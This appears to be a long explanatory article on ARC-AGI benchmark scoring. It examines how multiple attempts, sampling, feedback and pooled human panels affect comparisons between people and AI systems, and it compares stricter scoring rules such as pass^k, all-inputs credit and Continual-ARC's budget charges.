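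OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, overtook Berman's first system in December 2024. By Berman's account, it scored 75.7% at $200 per task. It is usually reported to have used 6 samples per task in that run and 1,024 in a second run with much more computing power. Both runs count as two-attempt results.

The contests limit how much computing time solvers can use. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target a year later, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% under the team name Fields Model. The scores don't show how each winning solution chooses its two outputs, but the solutions are open source, so anyone can look this up.

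Frieder describes an agent system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system tests the programs behind its outputs and then revises the outputs, so checking, selecting and writing new candidates overlap. The contest's time limit allowed an average of three minutes per task. The system runs a language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder shrank by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per number. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

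A fast solver leaves time to run another. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which uses no neural network, finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. They ran NVARC in the remaining hours, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Two solvers this different are likely to fail on different tasks, so running both improves coverage more than extra samples from either one would.

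### Is a score from many samples the same achievement?

Solvers choose their outputs using only what the task provides. Someone with a new problem and no answer key could run the same programs, hold the same vote and get the same two outputs. Only the choice between those two depends on the grader.

Checking is also part of solving an ARC task, since a rule has to account for the demonstrations, and a person who never compared a guess with them would be solving the puzzle badly. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues took two programs written by the model and let an automatic search modify them, guided only by how well each variant reproduced the demonstrations. Without any further calls to the model, this solved 9.2 more tasks than submitting the two programs unchanged. The same search without the model's programs found nothing that fitted the demonstrations on any of the 120 tasks, so checking could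 repair a nearly correct idea but still needed the model to supply it.

On the other hand, a score obtained this way describes a whole system, and its users may see much worse results from the model inside it. A person who asked Berman's 2024 model for an answer directly could expect 14%, not 53.6%. In its account of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) gives a similar comparison for a system by the company Poetiq. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task, and Poetiq's refinement loop raised this to 54% at $31. The extra 23 points cost 38 times as much per task. (Land lists 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but this appears to be the Poetiq result.)

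A correct answer chosen by a vote is also weaker evidence of understanding than one chosen by a check. If 30% of a solver's samples are the correct grid, voting can raise its success rate from 30% to nearly 100% without changing how it interprets the puzzle. This makes the system more dependable, which is valuable, but 70% of its samples are still wrong.

The amount of work in a single pass varies widely. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower mode, used 138,000. Each produced one answer, but the longer reasoning had room to try and reject many hypotheses. TRM's "single pass" is also misleading because the network has already trained on altered copies of each task's demonstrations. It relies on a label to identify each task, and when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels, accuracy dropped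 to zero, even with all 1,000 votes.

Cost is therefore a better basis for comparison than the number of samples, which is why ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task. However, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* objects that the plotted costs exclude the enormous expense of pretraining commercial language models but include the cost of training small networks during the test. It adds that a cost "per task" means little for a network that trains on all the test tasks at once.

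Sampling and selection may also become harder for testers to detect. ARC Prize expects companies to build refinement loops like Poetiq's into their commercial models. A tester who called such a model once would receive one grid and could not tell whether it was the only candidate or had been selected from hundreds.

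## Do people and machines get the same number of attempts?

People also try and reject ideas before they submit a grid, so they can search as much as a model does before answering. Submitted attempts are easier to count, and the rules for these have usually favored people. Most studies gave people three attempts instead of two and let them find out that an answer was wrong before they tried again. One widely quoted human score also pools the successes of several people.

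### Who finds out that an answer is wrong

Machines get no feedback between attempts, either in the contests or on the ARC Prize leaderboard.

In the largest study of people, *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five tasks each from the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people up to 75 tasks each from the public training set. The other two large studies are Moskvichev and colleagues' ConceptARC experiment and Chollet and colleagues' testing of candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2.

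| Study | Attempts | Did people learn that an attempt was wrong? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues | 3 | yes | no limit per task |
| Ahn and colleagues | 3 | yes | 2 hours for up to 75 tasks |
| Moskvichev and colleagues | 3 | almost certainly | about 45 minutes for 17 tasks |
| Chollet and colleagues | 2 counted | unclear | 90 minutes for as many tasks as possible |

Moskvichev and colleagues don't mention feedback, but participants described their solution in words after solving a puzzle, so anyone given another try instead would have known that their last answer was wrong.

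The ARC-AGI-2 testing is harder to interpret. A task qualified only if enough people solved it "within their first two attempts", which suggests that testers could continue after two attempts and knew when they had failed. But Chollet and colleagues count any look at a task lasting more than five seconds as an attempt. Read literally, the rule allows two such looks, with no stated limit on how many grids a tester could submit during each. ARC Prize wrote at the launch that the human rule "matches the rules we hold for AI". Both rules allow two attempts, but it isn't clear that people and AI systems get the same feedback or that "attempt" means the same thing for both.

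### What a second try after "incorrect" is worth

An ideal solver could plan its second answer without being told that the first was wrong, but real solvers seldom do. Suppose a person produces the correct grid 30% of the time, one tempting wrong grid 50% of the time, and various other wrong grids the remaining 20%. With two independent tries and no feedback, the person succeeds 51% of the time. If the person is told that the first answer is wrong and doesn't submit the same grid again, the success rate rises to about 66%, mostly because the person can make the tempting mistake only once.

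Ahn and colleagues found that people often made the same tempting mistakes, submitting identical wrong grids on their first attempt. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people got the answer right first time, but more people submitted one of three wrong grids.

Even without feedback, a solver could avoid repeating a wrong answer by always submitting two different grids. Feedback is harder to replace when the error is a slip, such as a miscoloured cell, because people seldom look for slips in a grid they believe is right. In a sample of people's errors on ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues found many careless mistakes, such as grids one row too large, and many near misses by people who had clearly grasped the concept. Without feedback, such a person might use a second guess to try a different and worse rule.

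LeGris and colleagues report people's accuracy after each attempt:

| ARC-AGI-1 set | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Public evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

In H-ARC, a second attempt adds more than 12 percentage points to people's scores on both the training and evaluation tasks, and a third adds about four. Ahn and colleagues report similar gains of 13.3% and 4.0% (presumably percentage points). People in H-ARC who failed on their first attempt succeeded on their second about 32% of the time on the training tasks and 24% on the evaluation tasks. When the Tiny Recursive Model's first answer was wrong, its second was right only about 5% of the time.

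People didn't always use the feedback. Among the first 340 participants, about 8% of the wrong second and third submissions repeated a grid that the same person had already submitted for that task. LeGris and colleagues then changed the software to reject repeats. Later participants therefore couldn't submit the same wrong grid twice, but a model called twice can.

After the first attempt, and before learning the result, participants wrote down how they had solved the puzzle, which may also account for part of the gains. Explaining a rule can expose a flaw in it, so some people may have been ready to change their answer before they were told it was incorrect. None of the four studies included a group that made two attempts without feedback, so how much the feedback itself helped is unknown.

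LeGris and colleagues compared people with two AI systems from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly, rose from 19.3% to 20.7% with a second attempt, and Greenblatt's program-writing system rose from 38.5% to 42.0%. The researchers took people's larger gains as evidence that people are better at learning from minimal feedback and correcting themselves. The comparison can't support this, because the systems received no feedback. Greenblatt's system had also chosen its first answer by a vote over thousands of programs, which leaves a second answer less room to raise the score.

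Newer models gain more from a second try, even one made without seeing the first. In Beger and colleagues' repeated runs on 48 ConceptARC test inputs, a second run would have corrected about 24% of o3's failures, 29% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 41% of Claude Sonnet 4's. These rates are close to or above the human rates in H-ARC, though ConceptARC's tasks are easier and some of Claude's failures were only formatting errors.

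### 91% or 73% on ConceptARC

There are two published human scores on ConceptARC: 91% within three attempts, from the 2023 study, and 73% on the first attempt, which Beger and colleagues calculated from that study's data. The two figures may not cover the same people, so the two extra attempts may not explain the whole 18-point gap.

Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants. They dropped 55 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "Nice", and 12 for failing at least two of three very simple attention-check tasks. Beger and colleagues don't say whether they applied the same exclusions. They also say the participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, but almost half of the original sample came from Mechanical Turk.

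The second discrepancy is probably an incomplete description. The 211 Prolific participants each faced about 12 scored test inputs, or roughly 2,500 in all. At 73% accuracy, they would have produced about 1,850 correct grids. Beger and colleagues analysed 2,456 rules that people had written for correct grids, so their data must also include other participants.

Exclusions could matter more. In the worst case, the 73% covers all 482 people, and the 67 whom the original study excluded got nothing right. The remaining 415 would then have scored about 85% on their first attempt, and the extra attempts would account for only six of the 18 points. This is very unlikely, because people wrote explanations only after solving a puzzle, so the 55 with bad explanations must have solved something. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev,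 2023) also reports that the full group of 482 solved 95% of the attention-check tasks.

In H-ARC, the second and third attempts together added about 16 points on each set of tasks. A similar gain would explain nearly all of the gap on ConceptARC.

Whether o3 outperforms people on ConceptARC depends on which human score is used. With one attempt, o3 scored 75.6% with Python and 77.1% without, slightly ahead of people's 73%. The repeated runs also give a rough estimate of how o3 would do with three attempts. It was right at least once on 39 to 41 of the 48 test inputs, or 81% to 85%, which is below people's 91%. However, only the people knew when they had failed in this three-attempt comparison.

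### The 100% panel and the 60% average

In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed human scores of 100% for the "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the "human panel (average)". Both come from tests on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. The first score is higher because it pools people's attempts.

According to ARC Prize's summary of the study, about nine or ten people attempted each task. Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least two people had solved one or more test inputs within two attempts, so the panel score is necessarily 100%.

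Pooling would produce a very high score even without this filter. Suppose that each of ten people has a 50% chance of solving a task within two attempts, independently of the others. The probability that at least two succeed is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} - 10\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 98.9\%$$

A group of people who each solve half of the tasks can therefore earn a panel score of 99%. Together they get up to 20 attempts at each test input, and the testers use the answer key to identify the correct ones. The 100% score is good evidence that people can solve the tasks, which is what the testing was for, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all.

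The average is the better measure of a typical tester, but its exact value is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues' histogram suggests that about 4.8 people solved the average task in the semi-private set, the hidden tasks used for the leaderboard. The success rate was therefore about 53% if nine people attempted each task, or 48% if ten did. Both figures are too high if the histogram counts people who solved only some of a task's test inputs.

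However, the assumption of nine or ten testers may be wrong. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, or a little over seven per test input. Dividing the attempts by the 1,417 tasks instead gives 9.5, so "nine or ten" may count a person twice on a task with two test inputs. With seven testers per test input, 4.8 successes would mean a rate of about 66%. The evidence fits a rate anywhere from about half to two thirds, which includes the official 60%.

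Chollet and colleagues also give averages of 62%, 66% and 75%. The 62% covers every candidate test input, including those the researchers later rejected. The 75% is an average over tasks. The easier public training tasks probably raise it considerably, so it is a poor guide to scores on the hidden tasks.

All these averages may understate what people could do if they tried hard on every task. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of $115 to $150 for attending. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on a test input and succeeded 62% of the time, so someone who spent ten more minutes on a hard puzzle to earn $5 would on average give up about $13 from easier ones. Testers could therefore earn more by abandoning hard puzzles, but any puzzle they had looked at for more than five seconds still counted as an attempt.

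In the launch post, ARC Prize lists an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and says that all its scores are pass@2, but 64.2% is H-ARC's result after three attempts. The two-attempt figure is 60.2%, so people's average on the older benchmark is almost the same as the 60% on the newer one, instead of four points higher.

How current systems compare with people depends heavily on whether the human baseline is the panel or the average tester. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, far above every estimate for an average tester but below the panel's 100%.

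### One person against one machine

To compare people and machines fairly, researchers need to give both the same number of attempts and the same feedback, report how much time each had, and compare one person with one machine.

First attempts are the easiest to compare, because neither people nor models have had feedback. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, people scored 47.8% and the Tiny Recursive Model scored 40.75%, a gap of seven points. With two attempts the gap grows to 16 points, but by then people know which of their first answers were wrong. For stronger models, the number of attempts no longer changes who scores higher. GPT-5.2 scored 77% to 81% on these tasks in single runs, well above people's score with three attempts and feedback.

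When a comparison allows several attempts, researchers could match the feedback by either withholding it from people or giving it to the model. Mitchell and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 on ConceptARC by asking for a different answer whenever it was wrong, up to three guesses in all. GPT-4 solved 33% of the test inputs, compared with 91% for people. The attempts and feedback were roughly equal, although GPT-4 read the grids as text and people saw pictures.

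H-ARC shows how much pooling people's results can distort a comparison with a machine. With two attempts, Greenblatt's system was 18 points behind the average person on the public evaluation tasks (42.0% against 60.2%). But for 97.8% of those tasks, at least one person found the answer within two attempts, and the system was 56 points behind this pooled score. A pool of people should be compared with an equally large pool of systems.

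Time is harder to equalise, because a minute of a person's thought is not equivalent to a minute of a model's computation. Researchers should at least publish the time limits and how they recruited and supervised people. Ahn and colleagues gave the same 75 tasks, with three attempts, to 40 people recruited through a university job board and 220 recruited on Mechanical Turk. The first group worked under supervision on a video call and solved 89.5% of the tasks, while the second worked alone and solved 80.1%. The groups also used slightly different interfaces. The nine-point difference is more than half the gain that H-ARC found from two extra attempts.

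A model that returns nothing normally gets a zero, but people's two-attempt average of 60.2% in H-ARC also doesn't count missing tasks as failures. Of the 946 people assigned evaluation tasks, 242 left some of their data incomplete. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the average to 52.4%, which LeGris and colleagues consider too pessimistic because people leave online studies for many reasons.

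The foundation matched the conditions for people and AI systems more closely in ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person saw a game only once and had a single attempt to beat it, and that people and AI systems received the same information. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games still relies on pooling results across people, because it requires only two people to have beaten each game.

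## Which scoring rules penalise guessing?

Allowing only one attempt stops a solver from submitting two rival answers, but the solver can still pick one at random and be right half the time if one of them is correct. A benchmark's designers can make guessing less rewarding by requiring several correct answers before giving any credit, or by deducting points for wrong answers.

### Every test input right

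Chollet's original rule gave credit for a task only if every test input was right, but most ARC tasks have just one. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, published in November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues apply the same requirement to ten. They built a generator for tasks about ConceptARC's 16 concepts and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks with three demonstrations and ten test inputs each. If $x_{t,i}$ is 1 when a solver gets input $i$ of task $t$ right and 0 otherwise, the strict score over $T$ tasks is

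$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,1}\,x_{t,2}\cdots x_{t,10}$$

One wrong grid makes the product zero. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right with one attempt at each. It solved at least one input on 93.2% of the tasks but all ten on 23.2%.

If the model had solved either all or none of the inputs in each task, the strict score would also have been 63.5%. If it had had the same independent chance of solving every input, the strict score would have been about 1%. The actual score was between these two, so the model was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others.

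Some of the erratic results must come from solvers that lack the right rule. For example, a solver's rule may work only when no two shapes touch, so it fails on inputs where they do. But slips in applying the right rule also lower the strict score, and their effect grows quickly with the number of inputs. On the original ConceptARC tasks, o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule. At that rate, with independent slips, a solver that always had the rule would get all ten inputs right only 66% of the time. If Qwen3.5-27B slips equally often, its 23.2% suggests it has the rule on about 35% of the tasks.

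Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a small network that treats the puzzles as images, on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.6% of inputs right and fully solved 2% of tasks. With 24, it got 77.4% of inputs right and fully solved 58.3% of tasks, far more than any of the large models did with three. This suggests that missing rules were VARC's main problem, although a network trained from scratch probably also draws grids better with eight times as many examples.

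A designer can also require a model to use the same rule in different ways, as *PotARCin* does with five further tests. Beger and colleagues chose this requirement over pass@2 as their main measure, and it changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest accuracy of the five models on ordinary output grids, at 63.4% compared with 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tests on 38.6% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax.

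GPT-5.4 did not always pass a task again after passing it once. It passed all five tests on 185 of 400 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks in both. Beger and colleagues then took 20 tasks that it had passed and tested it on each one ten more times with new examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks.

### Every run right

Repeating the whole test is another way to check for luck. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ independent runs succeed. The benchmark has AI agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Consistency matters in this setting because a failed run can leave a customer with the wrong refund, whereas a programmer can keep generating code until it passes the tests.

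If a run succeeds with probability $p$, then all $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, pass^3 is 51.2% and pass@3 is 99.2%, so the same solver looks mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the rule. To estimate pass^k from $n$ runs of which $c$ succeed, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of groups of $k$ runs in which every run is a success, and average it over tasks:

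$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all of eight runs.

Newer models have the same problem. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of each model on auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single runs, with a pass@3 of 82% and a pass^3 of 54%. The gap is narrower than in the example because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tied at 29% with one run, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs per model on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of them and every time on 11%.

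Pass^2 adds no information to pass@1 and pass@2. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that the chance of at least one success in two runs (pass@2) and the chance of two successes (pass^2) always add up to twice the average success rate (pass@1). In the earlier example of five samples with two correct, pass@1 was 40% and pass@2 was 70%, so pass^2 must be 10%, which is as far below pass@1 as pass@2 is above it.

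This requirement applies to repeated calls to a model. A contest entry that submits two different grids can never have both right, so the requirement makes sense only if the entry is run several times from scratch and limited to one answer per run.

The main weakness of pass^k is that it rewards any kind of consistency. A solver that always returns the same grid has a pass^k equal to its pass@1, however it arrived at the grid. If it always picks the leftmost of two candidate rules, it will pass every run when that rule happens to be the intended one.

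Faghih and colleagues partly address this by rewording the question for each attempt. In their controlled tests, the chance of five successes was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower with five different wordings than with five samples of one wording. On ARC, testers could rotate or recolour the grids between runs, which would expose rules that depend on the digits used for colours. These changes would not expose an unintended rule that still works after them, such as one that picks the most common colour instead of the colour of the largest object.

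### Between any and all

Several measures fall between "at least one" and "all". *G-Pass@k*, as defined in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), requires at least a chosen proportion $\tau$ of $k$ samples to be correct. With $c$ correct samples out of $n$, the estimate for one problem is

$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{c} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the solver with $p = 0.8$, requiring two successes out of three gives 89.6%.

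In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues propose a simpler measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a proportion $\tau$ of its samples. They compare a model that has a 50% chance on every problem with one that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Raising $\tau$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the first model's Cover@τ from 100% to zero, while the second model's stays at 50%.

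Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average, over all thresholds τ, of Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. The weight is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. For pass@2, ARC's usual measure, three quarters of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.5, so the score mostly reflects whether a solver succeeds at least occasionally. They also tested a seven-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problem. It solved 14.9% of them at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After training with the best of several methods, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

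These measures tolerate an occasional failure, but someone has to choose the threshold, and estimating a success rate takes many more than two samples. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids a threshold by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the solver's success rate on a task. This value is 1 when the solver always gets the same result and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A solver that fails every attempt also scores 1, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

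Which model looks better often depends on whether the measure is lenient or strict. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success rates were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts and the other was more likely to succeed in all five.

### Charging for wrong attempts

Examiners dealt with guessing long before AI benchmarks existed. The classic correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test with $C$ options per question is

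$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

where $R$ is the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones, and blanks cost nothing. With five options, each wrong answer costs a quarter of a point, so a student who guesses blindly gains nothing on average. The SAT, the American university entrance test, used this deduction until 2016. It assumes that students either know an answer or have no idea. A student who can rule out three of the five options still gains three eighths of a point, on average, by guessing between the other two. The deduction also favours bold students over cautious ones who know just as much but leave more questions blank.

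The formula barely penalises guessing on ARC if $C$ is the number of possible grids, because each wrong attempt then loses almost nothing. It could work if $C$ were the number of *plausible* grids. With two plausible grids, a wrong attempt would lose a full point, so a solver that submitted both would score zero. But nobody knows how many plausible grids a task has, and the number depends on how well the solver understands the task.

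Answer-until-correct scoring lets a student keep trying and gives fewer points for each further try. In the 1920s, the psychologist Sidney Pressey built a testing machine that could be set to stay on a question until the student pressed the right key, and it counted the presses. The simplest version for ARC would give full credit for a correct first attempt and half credit for a correct second one. A solver's score would then be halfway between its pass@1 and pass@2.

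In 2019, Chollet proposed scoring solvers by how much feedback they need. A solver could request new test inputs for the same task, answer them and learn whether it was right, until it was able to answer any new input reliably. A lucky guess would help little under this rule, because the solver would have to keep answering new inputs correctly.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, built a benchmark on this idea and released it in November 2026. Its main version presents 25 of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks eight times each, with a new input every time. The solver starts with the input and a label for the task, but no demonstrations. It can request up to eight demonstrations at a cost of one unit each, and it can submit answers until it is right or has been wrong eight times. Each wrong submission also costs one unit. If $w$ is the number of wrong submissions and $d$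 the number of demonstrations, the charge is

$$c = \begin{cases} w + d & \text{if the solver succeeds} \\ 16 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a solver requests three demonstrations, gets one answer wrong and then succeeds. It has used four of its 16 units, or 25% of its budget. If it fails on the next input, it uses 100%. Across the two inputs, its average budget use is 62.5% and its success rate is 50%.

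A solver that fails receives the full 16-unit penalty, so that giving up never leads to a lower penalty than asking for help. If the penalty for failing counted only what the solver used, a solver that failed after eight quick guesses would receive eight units, while one that requested eight demonstrations and succeeded on its second answer would receive nine.

The charge can show differences that the success rate does not. GLM-5.3 Flash, running in software that let it keep notes between inputs, solved nearly everything. But even after it had seen every task, it used an average of 13.6% of the budget on each input it solved, compared with 17.5% when its notes were wiped every time. A solver with perfect memory would have used none. The notes therefore helped much less than one would hope for a model that had already solved the same tasks.

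The unit values are arbitrary, however, and different behaviour can produce the same average. A solver that succeeds on every input after using eight units averages 50% of its budget, as does one that solves half of the inputs immediately and fails on the rest. Lenton and colleagues therefore also report the success rate.

The penalties can also make guessing the better option. A solver that finds two rules equally likely loses half a unit on average if it submits one answer and then the other, but it loses a whole unit if it asks for a demonstration that shows which rule is right. With three equally likely rules the expected losses are equal, and with four the solver loses less by asking. In the two-rule case, the solver still learns from guessing, because the verdict shows which rule is right. If it remembers this, it won't need to guess when the task returns.

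### Charging for actions

ARC-AGI-3 has no predicted grids to count. A solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it takes to complete each level compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the solver takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

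A solver that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also squares the 1.15 cap, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. A solver that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7%.

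Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for exploring by trial and error. If a solver wastes five actions on a wrong theory before completing a ten-action level, its score falls to 44%. Only actions in the game count, so the solver can consider and reject any number of plans internally without penalty.

Luck can still affect the score. ARC Prize found at least one level where players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and a bad choice ruled out the shortest solution. It called this the "luck factor". The original baseline was the second-best human player, who had probably chosen well by chance.

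A level might have two identical doors, one leading to a solution in 10 actions and the other to a solution in 20. If ten people play it, at least two will almost certainly pick the shorter route, so the second-best player takes 10 actions. With that player as the baseline, a solver that picks the longer route scores 25%, although reasoning could not have helped it choose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline changed to the median player on April 14, 2026. With ten players, that is the sixth-best, who is more likely than not to have taken 20 actions. If so, a solver that picks the longer route scores 100%, and one that picks the shorter route reaches the cap, which was raised from 100% to 115% at the same time.

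When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best models scored 0.5% or less. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A score this high can't come from trying actions at random, but the 37-point gap between the set-ups shows that action efficiency also depends on how much a solver can remember.

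### A hedger and a careless solver

A good scoring rule gives a low score to a solver that can't decide between two rules for a task, without punishing one that has the intended rule but sometimes slips. The table compares three imaginary solvers. The careful one always applies the intended rule correctly. The careless one has the intended rule but gets one grid in ten wrong, independently. The hedger has two equally plausible rules that always give different outputs, one of which is intended. It submits both outputs if it has two attempts, and otherwise picks one rule at random and uses it for the whole task.

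| Scoring rule | Careful | Careless | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, either of two attempts right | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| One input, one attempt | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| All ten inputs, two attempts each | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All ten inputs, one attempt each | 100% | 35% | 50% |
| One input, all three runs right | 100% | 73% | 12.5% |
| One input, half credit for a second attempt | 100% | 94.5% | 75% |
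| One input, one attempt, a point off if wrong | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Continual-ARC, share of budget left after wrong answers | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The hedger scores 12.5% over three runs if it picks a rule independently in each run, but 50% if it makes the same choice every time.

Requiring all ten inputs to be right gives the worst ranking. With one attempt per input, the careless solver scores lower than the hedger, even though the careless solver has the rule on every task and the hedger has settled on it only half the time. With two attempts per input, the hedger gets full marks. Taking a point off for a wrong answer separates the two solvers most clearly, but only because the penalty suits a choice between exactly two candidates. Half credit for a second attempt is less severe and doesn't depend on knowing how many candidates there are.

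All of these penalties are unfair when a task is ambiguous, so strict scoring needs carefully checked tasks. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed the tasks for ConceptARC-100 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. Another remedy, used in Continual-ARC, is to let a solver that finds two rules equally plausible give up one unit for another demonstration.

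## How should multi-attempt scores be reported and compared with single-attempt scores?

The best-known ARC scores still use the lenient rule, which gives full credit if either of two attempts is correct. In November 2026, ARC Prize's table of model scores, *Results*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on a separate set of hidden tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

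The table has no column for the number of attempts, but these are all two-attempt scores. The research group Epoch AI lists a limit of two attempts per test input on its ARC-AGI-2 page, and ARC Prize's 2026 contest rules require two outputs for each input. GPT-6.2's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt is therefore probably lower than its score of 95.8%, but the score alone doesn't show how much lower.

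### Bounds on single-attempt accuracy

Let $b$ be the share of test inputs on which both attempts are right and $e$ the share on which exactly one is. Pass@2 is $b+e$, while the average accuracy of the two attempts is $b+e/2$. The average therefore can't be higher than pass@2 or lower than half of it:

$$\frac{\text{pass@}2}{2} \le \text{average accuracy} \le \text{pass@}2$$

If GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts, its single-attempt score could be anywhere from 47.9% to 95.8%. With $k$ attempts, the lower limit is pass@k divided by $k$, so the range widens as more attempts are allowed.

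The bottom of the range is implausible for a model on the leaderboard. Its two attempts are separate calls with the same prompt, so for any given input they should be independent. Pass@2 is then $2m-m^2-v$, where $m$ is pass@1 and $v$ is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Since $v$ can't be negative,

$$m \ge 1-\sqrt{1-\text{pass@}2}$$

For GPT-6.2, this raises the lower limit on pass@1 to about 80%, ignoring random variation in a single run. Its pass@1 would be that low only if every input were equally hard for the model. Real inputs vary widely in difficulty, so its pass@1 is probably well above 80%.

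Going further requires data on individual attempts. Here are four imaginary models that each solve 115 out of 120 test inputs:

| Both attempts right | Exactly one right | Neither right | pass@2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0 | 5 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 105 | 10 | 5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| 76 | 39 | 5 | 95.8% | 79.6% |
| 0 | 115 | 5 | 95.8% | 47.9% |

ARC Prize publishes model outputs for the public tasks, so anyone can fill in such a row for those. For the hidden tasks, the foundation would have to publish only one more number per model, the share of inputs on which exactly one attempt was right. It could do this without revealing anything about the tasks.

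For contest entries, the accuracy of the preferred output is more informative than average accuracy across both outputs. An entry that always submits two different grids can never have both right, so its average accuracy is always exactly half its pass@2. For the 2026 winner, that would be 45.6%, half its pass@2 of 91.25%. Its preferred output could be right anywhere from 45.6% to 91.25% of the time if it ranks its outputs sensibly. The organisers could calculate this from the submitted files if they asked entrants to put their preferred output first.

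### What testers and companies disclose

ARC Prize's testing policy is unusually open. It publishes its testing code and the settings for each model, and it discloses any tool use and any reasoning level it left out because runs kept failing. According to its leaderboard notes, it marks missing answers as wrong. An outside panel that includes Melanie Mitchell reviews the methods.

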